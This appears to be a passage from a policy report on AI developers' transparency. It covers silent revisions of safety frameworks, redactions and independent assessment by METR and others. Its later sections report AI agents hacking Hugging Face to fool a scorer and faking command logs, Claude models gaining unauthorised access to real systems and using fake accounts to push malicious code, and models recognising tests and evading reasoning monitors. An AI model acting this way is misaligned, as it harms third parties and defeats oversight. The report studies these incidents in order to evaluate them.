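The differences between companies are more informative than the average. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and neither shared any information about its models' risks or how it reduced them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. xAI had published a safety framework by then, so publishing one evidently doesn't guarantee that a company discloses anything about the risks of the models it sells. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depended mainly on how much each company chose to prioritise it. The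 index came out in December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it is a useful baseline for judging whether the law changes how much companies disclose.

### Measuring silent revisions

A clear promise is useful only if the reader knows it is still in force. Developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined whether readers can learn what changed by reading the developer's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

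Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, which gave Zhu twelve pairs of consecutive versions to compare. Zhu traced 710 commitments across these pairs, counting anything a developer undertook to do, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

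A commitment could stay the same, become stronger or weaker, disappear, move to another document, or be new. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its trigger, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, for example, while rewording a sentence at the same strength is not. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn of each material change, and gave it one of three codes:

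- **Announced:** the account identifies the change and its direction. In 2026 Meta stopped ruling out the release of models that reach its "high" risk threshold, and its changelog said that the measure had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
- **Partly announced:** the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".
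- **Silent:** the account doesn't mention the change at all. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. Its 2025 framework made outside evaluation discretionary, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways, depending on whether a partial announcement is good enough:

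strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes. Together they contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64% (252 ÷ 392). The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30% (118 ÷ 392).

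| New version | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
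| Meta 2 (April 2026) | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2.0 (July 2026) | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

### One revision up close

Google DeepMind introduced version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025 with a blog post called "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". Zhu found 32 material changes in the new version. The post identified 8 of them, partly announced 11 and left out 13, so it did not fully announce 24 of the 32 changes, or 75%.

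One partly announced change was to the threshold for models that speed up AI research. In the blog post, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to make AI progress accelerate substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 covers a model that "has been used" to make progress accelerate substantially "from historical rates". The old wording gave readers a period to compare with and a rough idea of how much acceleration would count. On a plain reading, the new wording also no longer covers a model that could cause such acceleration but has not yet been used to do so.

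Other changes made the framework harder to check. Stelling and colleagues, who compared the same two versions, note that under version 2.0 a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated", but under version 3.0 it "may be updated if deemed necessary". Version 2.0 named three internal councils that oversaw the framework, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". If Google DeepMind never updated a safety case, an outsider could have called that a breach of the old text but would struggle to do so under the new one.

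The revision also strengthened seven commitments. The blog post fully identified three of these, but none of the seventeen that Google DeepMind loosened.

The company's next revision, in April 2026, was better. It strengthened more commitments than it weakened, and a six-item changelog brought the strict rate down to 48%. But the changelog still didn't fully identify any of the six changes that weakened commitments.

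### Are developers quieter about bad news?

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This doesn't mean that the frameworks lost three-quarters of their content. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and if these count as changes too, the share that loosened something falls to about 48%. Zhu also classed a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without those mixed cases the figure is 70% instead of 75%. (Why developers loosen their commitments is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

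By the strict measure, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations. The people who write a changelog may describe the changes they set out to make and overlook the rest, but then they should omit weakenings and strengthenings about equally often. Or an organisation that wants to look responsible may emphasise its additions and say little about the commitments it has relaxed. Zhu thinks the figures fit the second explanation better, but draws no conclusion about anyone's motives.

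The lenient measure gives less support to that reading. Developers left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether, a gap that chance could easily produce. They seem to have mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but described the weakenings more vaguely. Even the strict result is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treats every change as independent, while a single blog post may cover dozens of them. The same pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions for which developers gave an account of the changes, but in Anthropic's version 3.0 the gap is only 77% against 75%, and that revision strengthened just four commitments.

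### How far to trust the numbers

Claude, Anthropic's language model, made the first pass at the coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. Later checks also used Claude models, so no human other than Zhu coded anything independently. Zhu had also designed the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested. Two further Claude models coded a sample, and their agreement with the final codes on what counted as announced was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers who use this scale usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

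When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because it depends on how generously the coder treats a vague mention. Both rates are also lower, at 49% and 20%, when the unit of analysis is a whole section of a framework. It is therefore safer to say that developers leave much of what they change unclear than to rely on any one percentage.

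Nobody has made the same count for other kinds of safety plans, such as those for factories, so there is no way to tell whether 64% is unusually high. Eight revisions are also too few to show much about the effect of SB 53. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it, but the two groups of revisions come largely from different companies. Only Google DeepMind and Anthropic appear in both groups, and Google DeepMind's rate fell while Anthropic's rose.

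In December 2025, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, whose rule on revisions follows the wording of SB 53 almost exactly. Anthropic seems to have written it for the law, but Zhu's figures come from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The study may therefore provide little evidence of how Anthropic handles revisions that SB 53 governs.

Specialists can find unannounced changes by comparing two versions of a document, and language models make this much easier, but the older version isn't always available. Zhu had to recover fourteen files from the Internet Archive and couldn't find three known versions. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of its compliance framework, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check the list against the texts. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework without changing the version number, so someone who had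 downloaded it in February would have had no reason to look again. The new file dropped the words "match or" from a passage on scope, and the framework apparently no longer covered models that match the frontier without exceeding it.

### A reason or a list?

Both California and the EU regulate how developers revise their frameworks. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year. The developer must publish a changed framework and a justification within 30 days only if the change is a "material modification", which the statute doesn't define, and it doesn't have to keep the old version online. The EU's Code of Practice, as Zhu summarises it, requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and to attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework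 changed. The changelog goes to the AI Office, which also has the earlier versions and so could check the changelog against them.

Zhu argues that these rules require the wrong thing. A justification explains why a framework changed, but a reader who wants to hold a developer to its word first needs to know what changed. Suppose a developer drops a numerical threshold and writes that it has "updated our risk criteria in light of experience". That justification might well satisfy SB 53, but readers couldn't tell from it that the threshold was gone. The EU's rule is closer to what Zhu wants, but a developer could arguably explain "how" its framework changed with an equally general sentence.

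Anthropic's account of version 3.0 illustrates the difference. It ran to more than 14,000 words, many of them on why the company had dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main reason was that the level of risk depends on every developer, so one company achieves little by pausing alone. But by the strict measure, the account failed to identify 58 of the 86 material changes. For instance, it didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

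Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Developers could also meet this requirement by publishing a redline, which marks every difference between two texts. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most of its smaller revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. The prose accounts published alongside it did not fully identify two of the five.

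One redline with five changes is weak evidence, and a redline is bound to do well on this measure because it shows every change. It can also hide an important change among hundreds of trivial ones, and it doesn't indicate whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment. If developers had to label the changes themselves, they might call a weakening a clarification. The proposal also wouldn't stop a developer from weakening its framework. Still, it would take little effort, since a developer has both texts and software can compare them in seconds, and it would give critics and prosecutors a dated record of what the developer had promised at any given time.

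A better rule would also need someone to enforce it. When xAI revised its framework on June 30, 2026, it loosened 24 commitments. One had set a numerical limit, a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK, which the new version replaced with a general promise to apply "risk acceptance criteria". Zhu found no published explanation. If the revision was a material modification, SB 53 required xAI to justify it by the end of July.

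### What developers may black out

Some vagueness has a legitimate purpose, and SB 53 allows it by letting developers redact what they publish for reasons such as security and trade secrets.

There is a strong case for letting developers withhold some details. A transparency report would help someone trying to grow a pathogen if it described exactly which steps a model could explain. A precise account of how a company protects its model weights would help a thief get past those protections. Protecting trade secrets also matters, though it is a weaker reason from the public's point of view. If a developer had to give its rivals every test it had paid to design, it would have less reason to design good ones.

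Readers are also better off with an open redaction than with a vague sentence. The developer must normally describe and justify what it removed, so readers at least know that something is missing. It must also keep the full text, which investigators can request.

But a developer can leave an awkward detail out of its framework or risk assessment summary from the start, and then it has no redaction to mark or explain. The rule therefore constrains a candid developer that writes a detailed document more than an evasive one that writes a general document.

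Security doesn't always require as much secrecy as companies might suggest. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon the highest score, 74%, for measures against model theft, because its framework spends nearly three pages on them and names particular encryption standards. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored 0%. Both companies have reason to prevent theft, so security alone can't explain why Amazon published so much more.

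Someone who suspects that a redaction hides something embarrassing rather than dangerous has little way to find out. The EU's AI Office can usually compare the public summary with the full framework, but in California the developer is in practice the first and often the only judge of whether its redaction was necessary. Lawmakers' knowledge of incidents can also be limited, because officials must weigh the same risks to security and trade secrets before they pass an incident report to the legislature or another agency, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

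## Can anyone check what developers say?

Outsiders can check a developer's claims in three ways. They can read what the company publishes and judge whether the argument is coherent. They can compare the claims with the company's other documents, rivals' documents and public events. Or they can inspect the company itself, including its models, records and staff. Anyone with time and expertise can do the first two, but inspection requires the company's permission or legal authority. SB 53 gives no agency routine power to demand access, so outsiders have mostly inspected American developers by invitation.

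### Reading and cross-checking from outside

At least a few people read these documents closely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, covers the catastrophic risks from the company's models in 186 pages. A LessWrong forum post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explained the report's three threat models: misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the report section by section, including a passage on agents that had run unrestricted and unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, found that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors.

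These readers drew public attention to details deep in a long document, but Anthropic had disclosed those details itself. Even careful readers can't report what a developer left out.

Comparing documents can reveal some of what reading each one alone would miss. Constantin noticed that Anthropic had downgraded its verdict since its previous report in February. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, compares companies' promises with their later publications. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards required by the company's own framework. The experts who grade companies for the AI Safety Index compare them with one another, again relying mostly on public evidence.

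Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, examined disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A model's chain of thought is the text in which it reasons before acting, and developers read it, usually with the help of another model, to catch bad behaviour. Davies and Bearman searched the disclosures for five indicators of how well this monitoring works. No company reported all five, though each indicator was reported by at least one. Outsiders could not easily reproduce the results because the companies had mostly used private tests and settings, and the lack of standard tests made it impossible to compare one company with another.

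### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, has done much of the inspection that developers allow. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read unredacted drafts and interviewed Anthropic employees. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), they saw five passages that Anthropic kept from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

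METR had less access for its October 2026 review of Anthropic's August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering its conclusions.

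Anthropic bases its case that misalignment posed little risk on eight claims. It argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that it would probably have noticed severe misalignment across many settings, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably contain much of the remaining danger.

The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. Those limits are temporary, so a company that relies on them, rather than on safeguards that can keep a more capable model fairly safe, becomes less safe with each improvement. The reviewers' conclusion also depends on tests not understating what the models can do, and Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger hidden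 abilities among the limitations of its analysis.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it existed. A report gives readers little reason to believe that the risk is low if the company would probably have written much the same report had the risk been high.

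The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion about an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's February models automating research was very low, but said that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

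### Deeper access, less public evidence

METR examined Anthropic much more closely for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount, test scores and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

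This access let METR dispute a statement in the public version of the August report, where Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the private version also put the central estimate just below 2, but added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

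However, the public could see little of the evidence. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

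In October, Anthropic had redacted nothing, but METR had seen little. METR had seen a lot more by November, though it could show readers much less of it. Some trade-off between access and disclosure is probably unavoidable, because the records that best reveal what happens inside a company are often also the ones its rivals most want. Readers who once had to trust Anthropic now have to trust METR's account of evidence they can't see or check themselves. That is an improvement if METR is more independent than Anthropic and competent to judge the evidence.

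### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

OpenAI limited the reviewers to events in the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the records they read dated from July 7 or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives July 7 to 13 as the period under review. OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13, but both were outside the review's scope.

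The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six dealt with the models and instructions involved, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, and whether the agents had concealed their actions or collaborated. OpenAI added one on whether the test itself had encouraged the bad behaviour. The investigators agreed not to examine:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
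- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the agents had compromised security, and whether they had used the same message board to attack anyone else;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

A regulator would probably have started with several of these. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had barely discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures". Their report explains in detail what the agents did and why, but it contains very little about what OpenAI's managers knew or should have done.

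Even so, the investigation corrected the public account. The investigators found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Most people had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. The investigators' early drafts pointed out gaps in the data, and in response OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them fuller records. On their last visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was a name used by two agents, one of which had helped to organise hundreds of others. If they had left after the two days originally planned, they might have published that mistake.

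The investigators couldn't read about 1,300 very long transcripts by hand in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to search the transcripts for signs of tampering. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of the commands an agent had run. All the fakes they noticed were small tests, but they couldn't rule out more sophisticated ones they had missed. They also couldn't run the main model involved.

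METR took no payment for the investigation, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private one. Evaluators that need to be invited back also have some reason to be lenient. METR knew companies might stop inviting outsiders if this investigation went badly for OpenAI, and it says this influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

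According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires complete transcripts, staff interviews, the ability to run every model involved and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI granted only part of this, although it cooperated voluntarily and METR praised its openness.

Preparing for an inspection can also help developers find their own problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, the company found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million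 transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity. Collecting data for other people may similarly have taught operators of American water utilities about their own problems.

### When a model recognises the test

A transparency report can mislead readers even if the developer is honest and outsiders check everything. The report describes how a model behaved in tests, but readers want to know how it will behave in use. The model may behave differently in use if it can detect when it is being tested.

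OpenAI published evidence of this problem in November 2026. According to passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. A reader can't tell from these results whether GPT-6.2 Astra has become better behaved or better at spotting simulations.

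Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in 2% of them. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real tasks but recognises 95% of tests, they will see only 0.5%. The published rate will have fallen by three-quarters with no change in the real rate.

Experts with much better access have had the same difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's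 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of the test. In March, test awareness had also been METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, because such awareness might weaken the company's evidence that the model was aligned (METR, 2026).

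Test awareness can make a model look worse as well as better. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed by September, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model that treats its targets as imaginary has less reason to hold back, so it may behave worse than it would if it treated them as real. Whether test awareness improves or worsens behaviour, the result is a poor guide to ordinary use.

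In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher makes the bleaker argument that models are becoming so aware of their situation that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would act if unconstrained. That seems too strong as a claim about every kind of test, because a model that solves a hard biology problem has the ability to do so whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The argument is more worrying for tests of a model's intentions and for tests that a model fails, since it might have failed on purpose.

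Reading a model's chain of thought may reveal whether it suspects a test, but this is also getting harder. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra showed a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use its reasoning, as Davies and Bearman note. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. A developer can instead study what its models do in real work, where there is no test to recognise, but mostly its own staff see those records.

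### What employees can safely report

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. They can report their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

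Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection.

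The dispute is over how few people the law protects. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments removed protection for contractors and staff in other roles, and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

"Illusion" goes a little too far, because California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a manager. It would probably protect an engineer outside the safety team who reported that a promised test never ran, since SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its own safety framework. The law would help much less if the company had never promised the test, because skipping it would then be legal even if it was dangerous. Vague frameworks therefore weaken employees' protection as well as the Attorney General's case.

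In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports of suspected violations of the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report such violations from retaliation. It covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, and in some circumstances it protects people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act. But most frontier developers are American, and an employee in San Francisco dismissed by an American company may find it hard to use a European right. The channel may still bring the AI Office information that it can follow up with its own powers.

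Neither SB 53's list of recipients nor California's general law mentions independent evaluators. This gap became important on October 9, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

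Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. That depends on what the three shared, with whom, and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company must be able to punish staff who leak secrets, even to a respected evaluator, or it will have good reason to keep evaluators out. But evaluators learn a lot from candid conversations, and employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to share may tell them less, even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Under SB 53, a safety researcher who told the Attorney General about a serious danger would have a strong claim to protection, but one who told METR the same thing would have to find protection outside that law.

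### Should outside assessment be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory assessment is that voluntary access leaves the developer in control. The AI Office is the only outside assessor below with a legal right to the information it sees.

| Assessor | What it can examine, or could | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists, The Midas Project, AI Safety Index graders | Mostly public documents | They can't see what a company leaves out |
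| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | No inspection; Anthropic could veto publication |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Internal data, staff and the private risk report | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages | 18 days, seven questions; OpenAI could redact |
| UK AISI | Models before release | Depends on developers' cooperation |
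| EU AI Office | Full frameworks and Model Reports, and models on demand | Need not share what it learns with the public |

A company with something to hide can refuse a voluntary assessment. Such assessments therefore reveal most about the developers that are already the most open, and even those developers could become less willing under commercial pressure. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wants investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a US air crash, required by law if companies won't grant it. A legal requirement would also mean that evaluators no longer had to stay on good terms with developers to keep their access.

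But a legal duty to hire an assessor doesn't make the assessor independent. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with this system. Under the usual rules, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

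Legislators could copy the central fund and the repeat measurements, but random assignment would be harder because so few groups can do the work. Those groups also tend to know the people they assess. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

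Anthropic has since loosened its control somewhat. According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*), it announced on October 15 that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their published risk analysis. This partly answers the complaints about staffing and vetoes, but not the one about authority, because a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily.

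Finding enough skilled assessors may be harder than making them independent. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Cotra points out that companies don't make standardised risk claims that someone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An auditor who certified such a model as safe would be guessing, and the certification would make that guess seem more reliable than it was.

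That is a good argument against certificates of safety, but a weaker one against checking facts. An assessor doesn't need a theory of misalignment to find that a company miscounted a survey answer, left its monitoring off, or skipped a test it had promised in its framework. Much of what METR and Redwood agreed to leave out at OpenAI was also factual, such as how far the agents had got into its systems. A law could start by requiring assessors to verify facts like these, and wait until the methods are better to require verdicts on overall risk.

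Security is a stronger reason for caution, because every outsider with deep access gives spies or competitors another possible route to a model's weights and training methods. Having assessors work at the company's offices on its computers, as METR's six do at Anthropic, reduces this risk but also lets the company see what they are doing. Tests can also cause harm. AISI deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, which was then its standard practice in hacking tests, but stopped doing so after the model's actions affected third parties.

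The financial cost of checking looks manageable for large companies. METR used $400,000 of computing credits at OpenAI, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of even the smallest "large" frontier developer under SB 53. Its assessment of Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's work, plus time from Anthropic employees. A full annual audit would cost more, and the burden would be heavier for a small company that had just crossed the computing threshold. For the largest developers, money is less scarce than people who understand frontier models well enough to question the companies that build them. Those companies would also like to hire many of these people.

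## Does public criticism cost a developer anything?

Outsiders found plenty to criticise in developers' documents and conduct during 2026. Criticism can make models safer through a developer's reputation only if the developer loses something as a result, such as customers, investors, staff or the cooperation of its rivals. The evidence on whether this happens is uneven, and most of it concerns events that people learned about from the news rather than from documents the law requires.

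### Consumers

Consumers would have to hear about a safety problem, connect it with an app they use, and care enough to switch. The clearest measured consumer reaction followed a dispute over military use. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it gave the US military unrestricted access to its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon instead. Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026), using data from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on February 28. One-star reviews rose 775%, and Claude became the most popular app in Apple's US store.

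Most users stayed, however. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but that was only 2% below the previous week, so much of the drop may have been an ordinary weekend dip. Its share of the US mobile market had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, which calls the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business".

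Some consumers will evidently punish a developer, at least briefly. But they were reacting to a simple news story about two companies making opposite choices, which they could follow without reading a system card. The Hugging Face attack was a better test of how consumers respond to a safety failure, but nobody appears to have published comparable usage figures for the weeks after it.

Users' responses to a hypothetical price rise give a rough idea of how readily they would leave. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor, and 14.5% said they would stop using AI tools. Asking the same question about a safety incident would show how much users care about safety compared with price, although people often don't do what they say they would in surveys.

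### Business customers

A business customer has more expertise than a consumer and more to lose. It could ask a supplier for its test results, write safety terms into a contract or move its spending to another supplier. The Hugging Face attack gave businesses a direct reason to worry because the victim was also a business. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the attack the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI has identified from its models.

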